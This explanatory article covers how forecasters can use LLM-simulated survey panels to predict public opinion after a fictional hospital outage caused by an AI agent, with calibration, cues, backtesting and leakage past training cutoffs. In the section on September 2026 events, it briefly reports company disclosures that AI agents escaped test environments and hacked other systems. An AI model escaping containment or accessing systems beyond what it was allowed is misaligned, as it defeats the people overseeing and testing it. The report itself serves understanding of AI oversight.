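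Li and Ji's choice of prompts matters more for an incident panel, because people building panels today choose prompts the same way. Li and Ji picked prompts by how well they reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, which is all a forecaster can do before an incident. The prompt that did this best gave the model answers from similar people. It made the simulated answers more realistic but the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine tests. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting the effect on environmental action rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that asked the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation had the lowest overall error on effects, under 6 points, but didn't consistently make the answers more realistic. A company that tunes its panel to match the overall results of its September survey may therefore make its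 forecast of the reaction to the outage worse.

Li and Ji also rewrote some messages to argue the opposite case, much like the vignette in which the AI agent saves the day. Predicted effects on beliefs and policy support moved in the right direction, but predicted effects on action changed inconsistently. Simulated action also followed belief too closely. In the test of GPT-4o-mini, the two had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.11 among real people. A simulated panel should therefore be better at forecasting opinions, such as agreement that "AI is developing too fast", than at forecasting how many patients will avoid hospitals that use AI.

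According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an average change, like the national shift. An interaction is a difference in how much groups change, such as Democrats reacting more strongly than Republicans to the same news. Forecasting the party gap after the outage is therefore riskier than forecasting the national shift.

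Forecasts of the difference between two vignettes also deserve less trust than forecasts of the difference between news and no news. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A megastudy tests many messages at once on the same outcome, and the messages often have similar aims, which probably makes them hard to rank. In the invented table, the 4-point difference between no known deaths and one death is weak evidence that a death would matter that much.

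### Whether to halve the prediction

The slope of 0.52 is for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and other models exaggerate by different amounts. *LLMs in the Lab* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on two kinds of experiment. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size and Perplexity came closest to the human data.

Results for the newest models differ even more. The 4.9-fold exaggeration that Park and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5.5 corresponds to a slope of about 0.2. Shao and colleagues found no exaggeration in Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer. They used it to recreate two experiments that told people how many others cared about climate change. In one, Americans learned that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. Each simulated participant answered with and without the message in separate sessions.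 The average effects on simulated participants' intentions were close to the human ones, and the data ruled out an overestimate of more than 0.08 standard deviations.

Sonnet also underestimated one effect. People's beliefs about what others think moved by 0.351 standard deviations, but Sonnet predicted a shift of 0.065. Halving a prediction that is already too small would make it less accurate. The human effects on intentions were small, and Sonnet met the researchers' standard only on outcomes where a forecast of zero also met it, so the close match is weak evidence that Sonnet would predict a large reaction accurately.

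A single slope may not be adequate even for one model. On data from the website Upworthy, Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* found that a straight-line correction missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors, far too much to be chance. More flexible methods, such as random forests, came within sampling error, but they need many past experiments to learn from, and there are no past hospital outages caused by AI agents. Slopes estimated from simulated individuals also may not apply to a model that estimates group percentages directly, which worked better on ordinary questions. A forecaster who asks for percentages directly can also ask for a range. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models to predict the results of economics experiments from their published plans, and the models gave wider ranges for the effects that proved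 harder to predict.

The cleanest way to estimate a slope is to save a model's predictions before anyone knows the results. Pfänder's experiment is well suited to this. Its plan, dated April 15, 2026, describes 20 messages and chatbot conversations, chosen from 105 proposals, that are meant to strengthen trust in climate scientists. The plan states that the researchers had not yet collected any data, so the results couldn't have influenced predictions saved at that stage. The experiment also surveys people from the control group and the five most effective conditions again about a week later, a follow-up that few simulations copy. Most evidence on simulated effects concerns answers given right after reading, whereas the outage forecast is for a poll at least two weeks after the event.

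### People who never read the vignette

Multiplying by the share of adults who hear of the outage accounts for people who never do, but those who hear won't all get the accurate description in the panel's vignette. Some will hear only after the pollster has called, and others will hear false claims that hackers caused it or that hundreds of patients died. The Ohio pharmacy technician might know more than the vignette contains, because her employer had to handle diverted patients.

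The remedy is to treat each account in circulation as a separate vignette. If *h* is the share of adults whose main source is account *v*, and *e* is the effect of that account after correcting for exaggeration, the shift before any elite cues is

$$\text{shift} = \sum_v h_v \, e_v$$

Suppose 40% of adults hear the main version, 10% hear of a "computer failure" and 10% hear a false rumor of twelve deaths. Halving the figures in the invented table gives effects of 10, 3 and 15 points, so the shift is 4 + 0.3 + 1.5, or about 6 points. Now suppose most news outlets call it a computer failure, and the shares become 15%, 40% and 5%. The shift falls to about 3.5 points, although 60% of adults have still heard of the outage.

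The people who hear about an incident are also not a random sample. Those who follow the news closely will hear first, and they probably have more settled opinions, which Renn's account of nuclear power suggests would move less. Imagine that 40% of adults follow the news closely, all of them hear about the outage, and their opinions move by 4 points. The other 60% would move by 14 points if they heard, but only a third of them do. A panel in which everyone reads the vignette moves by 10 points on average, and multiplying that by the 60% of adults who hear gives 6 points. The correct answer is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 14, or 4.4 points. A forecaster can avoid this error by estimating exposure separately for people with high and low interest in the news, provided the respondents' descriptions include that interest.

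### Models' attitudes to AI

Unusually for a polling tool, a language model may have to answer questions about an AI failure that involves its own developer's product or even a version of the model itself. Companies also train their models to be helpful and even-tempered, which could soften the anger they simulate.

Peng's twins tolerated algorithmic hiring, and another study also suggests that simulated respondents lean in AI's favor. In the first study in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model rewrote news articles to remove their bias, and the researchers tested whether this made readers more receptive. All four predicted effects, including greater openness to the article's perspective, appeared in every simulated sample, but none appeared among real people. The paper concludes in the second half of its title that language models overestimate their own effectiveness. The simulated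 samples may instead have exaggerated the effects as they usually do, in which case the same thing would have happened if a human editor had rewritten the articles.

*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* compared simulated and real reactions to Serbian social media posts. The simulated users were too positive, by up to 13 percentage points, across models and prompts. The researchers think this bias must be corrected before such simulations are used to anticipate backlash, which is roughly what an incident forecast does.

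All of this evidence is indirect, because it concerns hiring, news articles and social media posts. It doesn't show how simulated respondents react to a serious AI failure, or whether they are more forgiving when the vignette names the developer of the model simulating them.

A forecaster can test for favoritism toward a developer cheaply. Take two models, each made by a different company, and write two vignettes that differ only in which of the two companies made the hospital's agent. Let *s* be the predicted shift, with the model's maker as the first subscript and the company in the vignette as the second:

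$$\text{favoritism} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{AB} - s_{AA}) + (s_{BA} - s_{BB})\big]$$

In an invented example, company A's model predicts 16 points when the vignette blames A and 20 when it blames B, while company B's model predicts 22 and 18. Each model predicts 4 points less when its own company is blamed, so the favoritism is 4 points. If the public dislikes company B more, that adds the same amount to both models' predictions for B and cancels out. A bias that every model shares, such as one in favor of AI in general, also cancels out, so this test can't detect it. Detecting it would require showing the same vignettes to real people.

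### From 20 points to 6

The panel's 20-point shift can now become a forecast. With the main vignette, the invented panel moved 20 points toward "too fast". Halving for exaggeration leaves 10 points among people who hear the news. If 60% of adults hear of the outage, the national shift is 6 points:

$$20 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 6$$

The forecast topline is therefore 64% plus 6 points, or 70%. The estimate from the nuclear accidents was also 70%, but the match doesn't support either method, because all the inputs here except the slope are made up. The calculation also leaves out elite cues and drift, and assumes that the reaction lasts until the poll. If half of it faded within two weeks, the topline would be 67%.

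The result is the product of the three inputs, so halving any one of them halves it. The inputs differ in how uncertain they are. This table varies one input at a time. The range for the panel's shift comes from the vignettes that mention AI, and the range for the slope comes from the results for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

| Input | Low value | Topline | High value | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
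| Panel's shift | 10 points | 67% | 30 points | 73% |
| Calibration slope | 0.2 | 66% | 1.0 | 76% |
| Share of adults who hear | 30% | 67% | 90% | 73% |

If all three inputs were at their lowest, opinion would hardly move, and if all were at their highest, it would shift by 27 points, bringing the topline to 91%. Neither extreme is likely. If the three errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of roughly 1 to 12 points. The slope is the largest source of uncertainty in that estimate, accounting for about half. The nuclear accidents gave a range of zero to 12 points, which is only slightly wider and cost nothing to obtain.

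Adding more simulated respondents wouldn't narrow the forecast's range. A pollster can find out within a day or two how many people have heard of the outage. The slope relating predicted to actual reactions is harder to estimate because it requires the same model's predictions for other events or messages, and real people's reactions to them.

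## Forecasting what politicians, companies and experts will do

The forecast of 6 points assumed that nobody in public life said anything about the hospital outage. But the president might defend AI on the first evening, the agent's developer might apologize, and security experts would go on television to explain what went wrong. Such statements, known as elite cues, can change people's answers again, even among people who never learned what happened at the hospitals.

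### How voters take cues from leaders

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's model, people first receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics. They then accept it or reject it, and mostly reject messages that they recognize as coming from the other side. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind first. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore

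$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive})$$

People who follow politics moderately often change their opinions the most, because they hear more than people who ignore politics and reject less of what they hear than people who follow it closely.

The model also predicts that people who follow politics closely will agree with each other when leaders of both parties agree, and split along party lines when those leaders disagree. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, liberals who followed politics closely were more likely than other liberals to support the war. By 1970, after prominent liberals had turned against it, they were more likely than other liberals to oppose it.

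Voters can reject a message from the other side only if they know which side it comes from. Many don't know this when the issue is AI, though almost everyone does when it is abortion. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters think their own party would handle it better. Until the parties' positions on AI are clear, the first prominent leaders to speak after an incident can determine the "Republican" or "Democratic" view of it.

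Voters often adopt their leaders' positions, though the two could also agree because voters choose leaders who already share their views. Gabriel Lenz tested this second explanation in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) with surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. Voters who learned a candidate's position often adopted it, and seldom switched candidates over it. Broockman and Butler (2017) persuaded state legislators to send constituents letters stating the legislators' positions, and found that constituents often came to agree, even when the letter gave little justification. Barber and Pope (2019) told some people that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump held.

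Cues influence people less when they know something about the policy. Bullock (2011) found that information about a policy could influence opinion at least as much as party cues did. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that arguments persuaded people about as well when their own party's leader took the opposite position. This gives some support to the formula for the national shift, which adds the effect of cues to the effect of learning of the event.

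### When cues outweigh the event

In the earlier invented table, news of the outage alone raises the share of people who answer "too fast" by 4 points among Democrats, 6.4 among Republicans and 3 among everyone else, or 4.9 points nationally. Suppose Trump then defends AI agents and blames the hospital company, which lowers the share among Republicans by 8 points. That share ends up 1.6 points lower than before the outage, even though the outage itself alarmed Republicans.

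Reversing the national shift with cues to one party is much harder. Republicans are 43% of adults in the example, so cues to them alone would have to lower their answers by more than 11 points to cancel the other effects. But if leaders of both parties called for limits on AI agents and moved every group by 6 points, the cues would contribute more than the outage, and the national shift would be almost 11 points.

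### Why leaders are harder to simulate than voters

A panel's errors about individual voters can partly cancel out, but there is only one president, and nothing cancels an error about him.

Leaders also choose their words to influence how people react. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that when the two companies warned about AI safety in September 2026, analysts told the Associated Press that they seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules. A company might therefore say something different if it expected a different reaction.

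Leaders respond to one another. Suppose each of four chief executives has a 30% chance of calling for a slowdown. If they decide independently, the chance that all four do is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If the other three each have a 90% chance of following once the first has called for one, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 22%. A simulation that asks four models to play the executives in separate conversations leaves out this influence.

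Leaders also follow polls, and some may soon follow simulated ones. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries in her interview with Karpas that elites will learn what the public thinks from AI and then "reflect that back to the public". If they do, a panel's mistake about voters could influence the cues those voters later hear from leaders.

Leaders are probably hard to forecast because of the pressures they face, not because they think differently from everyone else. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a review by Kertzer of 162 experimental effects measured on both elites and the public. More than 98% did not differ in direction, and almost 90% did not differ in size, though other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear issues. But these experiments measure private answers to hypothetical scenarios, while a senator responding to the outage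 must also consider donors, the next election and what the president has just said.

### Simulated legislators

A forecaster does know far more about a senator than about an anonymous survey respondent, because senators leave behind votes, speeches and interviews. In Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, this record was enough to rank the US Senate. They asked ChatGPT which of two senators was more liberal or conservative, for all 5,151 pairs of 102 senators, and turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches:

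$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$$

Here "beating" another senator means being judged the more conservative, and λ is a senator's score. The scores correlated at 0.967 with a standard measure based on voting records. Much of that correlation comes from telling Democrats and Republicans apart. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats alone and 0.649 among Republicans alone.

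A second ranking, on gun control, is more relevant to incidents. In June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Congress passed a gun law with the votes of 15 Republican senators. The vote came after ChatGPT's training cutoff, yet its ranking helped explain which Republicans voted yes, even after accounting for their general voting record. Wu and colleagues fitted their statistical model to the votes themselves, so the test shows that the ranking contained useful information about who would break with their party, but not that anyone could have forecast the bill or how many Republicans would support it.

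*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) is the best test of predicting votes held after a model's training cutoff. It simulated 710 members on 47 important votes in 2024. Its main model, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, had a training cutoff before the first vote. The model received each member's name, country, party and other basic facts, along with anonymized speeches from the debate.

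The simulation scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure that penalizes both missed votes and false alarms and equals 1 when every prediction is right. Always predicting the most common vote scored 0.666. The model correctly predicted a political group's majority position 86% of the time. It did best on center-left and progressive groups and worst on those at the edges of the political spectrum. It almost never predicted an abstention, which could matter after the outage, when many politicians will avoid taking a position until they know more.

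The speeches may have mattered less than the members' identities. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the real speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite case, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753 in a version where the model answered without reasoning first. So the simulation mostly reproduced how members with those affiliations usually vote. A forecaster on the first night of an incident would have no floor debate to give the model, but might still do fairly well as long as politicians divided along their usual lines.

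Naming the politician is important. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers told 42 models to vote as an unspecified member of the US Congress, the models' votes placed them between the two parties. A generic "senator" is therefore likely to be more moderate than most real ones.

A high score on past decisions also needs checking for leakage, where the model has already seen the outcomes in its training data. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee that sets US interest rates, with members that read economic data, debate and vote. It correctly predicted 93.75% of the decisions at meetings in 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 out of 16. Interest rates are also unusually easy to forecast because the real committee signals most of its moves, whereas nobody will signal a response to an outage before it happens.

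### Simulated experts

Reporters covering the outage would call cybersecurity professionals, and *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could stand in for them. Six professionals from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks, answered questions about AI in their work. Six models then answered as those six people, ten times each.

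The real experts disagreed a good deal, while the simulated ones tended toward moderate answers that resembled generic best practice. The simulated answers' similarity to those of the real experts was low, and in most cases zero. Six people are too few to establish how large the error is. The models were also fairly old or small, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

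For the comparison over time, which doesn't depend on those six people, Giarimpampa and colleagues asked the models to reproduce the results of the SANS Institute's industry survey of security centers for every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. They added GPT-3.5, whose training cutoff was in 2021, to see whether accuracy would fall after that date. It didn't, but only because accuracy was low both before and after the models' cutoffs. The simulated results also barely followed the changes in what real practitioners said. Each model gave much the same results every time it ran, so a forecaster who checked only for consistency would have missed the errors.

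After an outage, a panel of simulated experts would therefore probably recommend sensible precautions and agree with one another too much. Real experts might argue in public about whether the AI agent or the hospital company was at fault, and that argument would itself be a cue. Simulated experts can still help a forecaster draft the positions real ones might take.

### Crisis games

In a crisis game, players act as decision makers and choose what to do as events unfold. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a game in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the second round, a new AI-enabled weapon misfires and kills or injures members of the Chinese maritime militia. The researchers also ran the game with OpenAI's models, each simulating whole teams and their discussions.

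The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the teams of human experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. For both the models and the experts, China's attitude after the misfire mattered, but the weapon's stated accuracy didn't.

The individual players were much less convincing. Their simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. So a forecaster can't count on a model to distinguish two senators who differ in temperament. Asking directly for the team's decision, without a simulated discussion, also changed how aggressive the result was.

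Predictions get worse as a crisis continues. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with MBA students in four simulations. Depending on the model, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The second-round results were hardly better than random guessing, which would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time because each decision had three to six options. The models agreed with the students most in a scenario about a US wildfire, in which the players included technology companies, a power utility and disaster agencies. That scenario is the closest of the four to a hospital outage, but it had only one round.

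A simulated leader's decisions sometimes depend more on the model than on the leader it is playing. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites an earlier study of almost 32,000 decisions in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile settings. A simulated Sam Altman might therefore behave differently depending on which company's model plays him. Rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, can also change a model's decision, according to research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

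Simulated groups are better at predicting which way a change in the situation will push a decision than at predicting the decision itself. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used simulated groups to repeat three foreign-policy experiments in which people deliberated as equals or advised a leader. One tested whether people judge the same proposal differently when it comes from an adversary. The simulated and human effects were in the same direction in five of six group comparisons. A forecaster could use such groups to predict whether a patient's death would make a committee more likely to act, but not what the committee would decide.

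### What earlier text predicted in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, at 10 a.m. Washington time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace of AI development. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, adds that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop."

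Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). By Wednesday, the technology industry was openly divided over the proposal (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

Finding signs of a move in the earlier record after it has happened doesn't show that a model could have predicted it, even if the model predates the move. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) used three models to rank 123 US federal agencies by how liberal people perceive them to be. All three models came out before the mass layoffs of federal employees in early 2025, and agencies that ranked as more liberal were more likely to suffer layoffs. But Wu chose to ask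 about ideology after the layoffs had begun and another researcher had linked the two. Someone making a forecast in January would have had to pick ideology from many plausible explanations.

A fair test considers only what a forecaster would have written on September 11. Trump's opposition was the easiest move to predict. He had dismissed fears of extinction the day before, and Stanciuc describes him as consistent in treating AI as a race with China. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause, so his support for restrictions was known.

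The companies' reactions were harder to forecast. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had asked the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development. The week before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no lab had solved alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. A forecaster with those two facts might have expected OpenAI to support a slowdown eventually, but would have been unlikely to expect it on the same day as three rivals. Neither fact would have been in the training data of a model with a June cutoff.

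Musk's reply to Amodei's essay can look predictable in hindsight, but an attack on the essay would have looked just as predictable. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which fits the reply he gave. But he also founded xAI that year, and Berkowitz notes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which would have fit an attack.

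The European Commission is easier to forecast in some respects because it works under published rules. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act had allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers, so anyone who had read the Act could expect the Commission to ask questions. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December 2026. Formal investigations were less certain because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

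Even after Trump's remarks, 73% of Republicans prioritized safety in AI and 18% prioritized innovation, according to *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that began two days later. Only 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% weren't sure, though 77% approved of him overall. A single poll can't measure whether his remarks changed anyone's mind, and some Republicans may not have heard them. But if most Republicans in a simulated panel put innovation first after reading the remarks, the panel probably exaggerates how readily Republicans follow Trump.

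### A mixture of scenarios

Nobody can reliably predict how leaders will respond, so the forecaster should write three or four scenarios, give each a probability, and run the panel under each. Each scenario should describe a sequence of statements over the two weeks before the poll, because leaders will respond to one another.

Each run adds the statements to the main vignette. The panel's estimate of the cue's effect is the difference between this result and the result with the vignette alone. That estimate must then be corrected for exaggeration and for people who never hear the statements. Suppose simulated Republicans move 28 points away from "too fast" after reading that Trump defends AI agents. If the panel doubles the true effect and half of Republicans hear the statement, the cue moves real Republicans by 28 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7 points. The first 0.5, the slope that corrects for exaggeration,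 comes from other kinds of messages, so it is only a guess here. Models' heavy reliance on party suggests that the true slope for cues may be lower.

All figures in the four outage scenarios below are invented. The shifts include the effects of the outage news from the earlier table, and the party gap starts at 22 points.

| Scenario | Probability | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else | National shift | Party gap |
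|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats demand limits, Trump defends AI | 50% | +6.0 | −0.6 | +3.0 | +2.8 | 29 |
| Leaders say little | 25% | +4.0 | +6.4 | +3.0 | +4.9 | 20 |
| Both parties demand limits | 15% | +8.0 | +11.4 | +6.0 | +9.2 | 19 |
| Trump attacks the AI developer, Democrats blame the hospital company | 10% | +3.0 | +13.4 | +4.0 | +7.6 | 12 |

If *p* is a scenario's probability and *s* its national shift, the average forecast is

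$$\sum_k p_k s_k = 0.5(2.8) + 0.25(4.9) + 0.15(9.2) + 0.1(7.6) \approx 4.8$$

The topline forecast is therefore about 69%. To get a range, the forecaster should pick a scenario at random, weighted by probability, draw a shift from that scenario's distribution, and repeat this many times. If the shift within each scenario has a standard deviation of 3 points, 80% of the simulated shifts fall between about zero and 10 points, which puts the topline between about 64% and 74%.

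The average party gap, 23 points, is a poor summary because none of the four scenarios ends near it, and readers could mistake it for a forecast that the outage will hardly affect the gap. The forecaster should instead report a 50% chance that the gap widens to about 29 points, a 40% chance that it narrows slightly to 19 or 20, and a 10% chance that it falls to about 12.

The probabilities are judgments, and the forecaster should record them before any leader has spoken. The forecaster should base them first on the public record, which is why the scenario in which Trump defends AI gets a probability of 50%. A language model can search that record and suggest responses the forecaster has overlooked, but its probabilities need testing like any other forecast. The last scenario has little support in earlier text, but it shouldn't get zero, because four rival executives agreed within nine hours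 and there was little earlier support for that either.

Errors in the scenario probabilities have little effect on the topline. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the first scenario to the one in which both parties demand limits raises the average shift by only 1.3 points. Errors in the estimated effects of the cues may matter more. AP-NORC conducted its September poll after the executives' call and Trump's reply, so the baseline already includes any effect they had. If Trump repeated his September message after the outage, Republicans would learn little new about his position, and an estimated effect of 7 points would probably be too large.

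As leaders respond, the forecaster can drop the scenarios that no longer fit. If Trump defends AI agents on the first evening and leading Democrats demand limits the next morning, only the first scenario remains. The forecast then becomes a topline of 67% and a party gap of about 29 points, and the forecaster should save this version alongside the original.

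## Testing the panel on questions and events after its training cutoff

The forecast topline for the hospital outage is now about 69%. Several of its inputs are guesses, and it can't be checked against a poll because the outage is fictional. A forecaster can judge how far to trust such numbers by running a backtest, which means forecasting the reaction to past events and comparing the results with the polls that followed. A backtest is informative only if the model had no access to the outcome.

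Suppose a forecaster asks a current model to predict how Germans reacted to the Fukushima accident. The training text includes the polls and years of articles about them, so the model can give the right answer without being able to predict reactions to new events. Leakage can also be indirect, since a model that has retained none of the polls may still infer from Germany's decision to close its reactors that opinion there had turned against nuclear power. Keeping the polls out of the prompt prevents neither kind of leakage, because the information is in the model's parameters.

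### Telling the model to ignore later events

The simplest remedy is to tell each simulated respondent the date of the survey and instruct it not to rely on anything that happened afterwards. *LLM Survey Framework* (Wu, Xi and Xie, 2025) used this method to simulate past surveys about inflation. Using GPT-4.1, at about half a cent per answer, it extended an experiment from ten real survey waves, held between 2018 and 2023, to more than 50 simulated waves going back to 1990.

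The economists checked the instruction by asking the simulated respondents about six major events, shortly before and shortly after each one. In the simulated August 2001, no respondents knew of the September 11 attacks, and in October all did. But 5% of respondents in August 2008 said they knew that Lehman Brothers had declared bankruptcy, which did not happen until mid-September. The economists attribute early answers like these to news coverage before the event. But nobody could have learned from coverage of a struggling bank that it had already gone bankrupt, so this looks like a small leak of later knowledge.

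A more serious weakness is that the check only measures whether a model reports knowing something. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured what models can answer. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and offered three or four possible values for each. They listed each value twice, once labeled as something the model already knew and once as a prediction.

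When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as of the end of the month before, the share of answers it labeled as known fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%, and guessing would have scored about 27%. In one case, given the date December 31, 2020, GPT-5 picked Intel's correct share price a month later, $55.51, from four options and labeled its answer a prediction. In an ordinary backtest, that answer would have counted as a successful forecast.

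Dropping the answers that a model labels as known doesn't solve the problem either. In a version of the test without a date, GPT-5 answered correctly on 61% of the facts it labeled as unknown. These are financial facts, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a poll result is also a number attached to a date, so there is no obvious reason to expect less leakage with polls.

In opinion forecasts, later events also influence answers to questions that don't mention them. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes a test in which three models had to pretend that their training had ended earlier. This worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when the later fact merely affected the answer. For example, a model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it says 2021, it is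 using its knowledge of the pandemic.

Knowledge of later events can affect simulated public opinion in the same way. A model told that it is February 2011 might never mention Fukushima and still simulate people who are more nervous about nuclear power than Americans were that month. The "before" answers would already contain part of the reaction, so the simulated shift would be too small. Two models that reason before answering did better on these indirect questions and succeeded 48% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that recall-based prompts also improve on plain instructions. Even at best, the models failed 28% of the time, which is too often for a backtest on famous accidents.

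### Models that have not read about the event

A model whose training ended before the event is a safer choice. The Ukraine test used GPT-3.5 for this reason, which is why the model's failure was informative. The forecaster needs to know when a model's knowledge actually ends, and Qian and colleagues estimated this from the quarter in which the model's accuracy dropped.

GPT-5's accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with the cutoff OpenAI gives. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, fell to chance after mid-2021, even though its stated cutoff is December 2023. The stated date was safe to use for both models, though much too cautious for Llama. Llama's responses still indicated knowledge of the answers until early 2023, so asking a model where its knowledge ends is less reliable than testing it.

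A model could fail questions about 2022 share prices and still answer many about 2022 politics correctly. For a backtest on AI incidents, the forecaster should therefore measure the cutoff with dated facts about AI, politicians and polls, leave a margin of a few months after it, and must turn off web search. The model in the backtest will always be older than the one available for the next incident, so its score may not carry over to the newer model.

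**Models trained only on dated text** would allow tests on much older events. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, trained chat models on text from before fixed dates and published the weights so that nobody can change the models later. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models with their cutoff year in their names. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes model families with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, and historical families with cutoffs in 1963 or earlier. A model with a 2010 cutoff could in principle read a description of the Fukushima accident and forecast the polls of 2011. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl would need models with cutoffs in 1978 and 1985, which neither group includes.

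These models are probably too weak to simulate a survey. Qian and colleagues tested eleven of them, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that they often chose the first option regardless of the question. Even when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer, accuracy was 25% to 30% both before and after the cutoff, which is about chance. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that versions with 4 billion parameters approach Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. Those are small models too, and LLaMA-7B came out in 2023. He and colleagues call their own models' accuracy a conservative lower bound. A good forecast from such a model would therefore be impressive, but a bad one might be due only to the model's small size.

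### Predictions registered before the survey

The outcome can't leak to the panel if it doesn't exist yet. Researchers can publicly register a panel's predictions after a pollster finalizes a questionnaire but before anyone answers it. This also prevents them from trying twenty prompts and reporting the best one. But they have to wait for the answers, and they can't register a forecast for an accident that has already happened.

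Bafna, MacComas, Gligorić and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used this method on the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of a new sample of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County. They built a digital twin of each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey from their demographic details and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey, on subjects such as local businesses, housing, transport and trust in Johns Hopkins University. The team registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, before the new survey began, and compared them with answers from 1,161 residents.

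Their main measure was the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the questions when ranked by average answer. It equals 1 if the order is the same for the panel and the residents, and is around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The team also ranked the questions by how much the answers varied and by how much groups differed. Since a sample of people is never perfectly reliable, they split the residents into random halves and calculated how well one half predicted the other, which gives a rough ceiling for the panel.

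| Questions ranked by | Panel and residents | Two halves of the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black–White difference | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time–unemployed difference | 0.57 | 0.55 |
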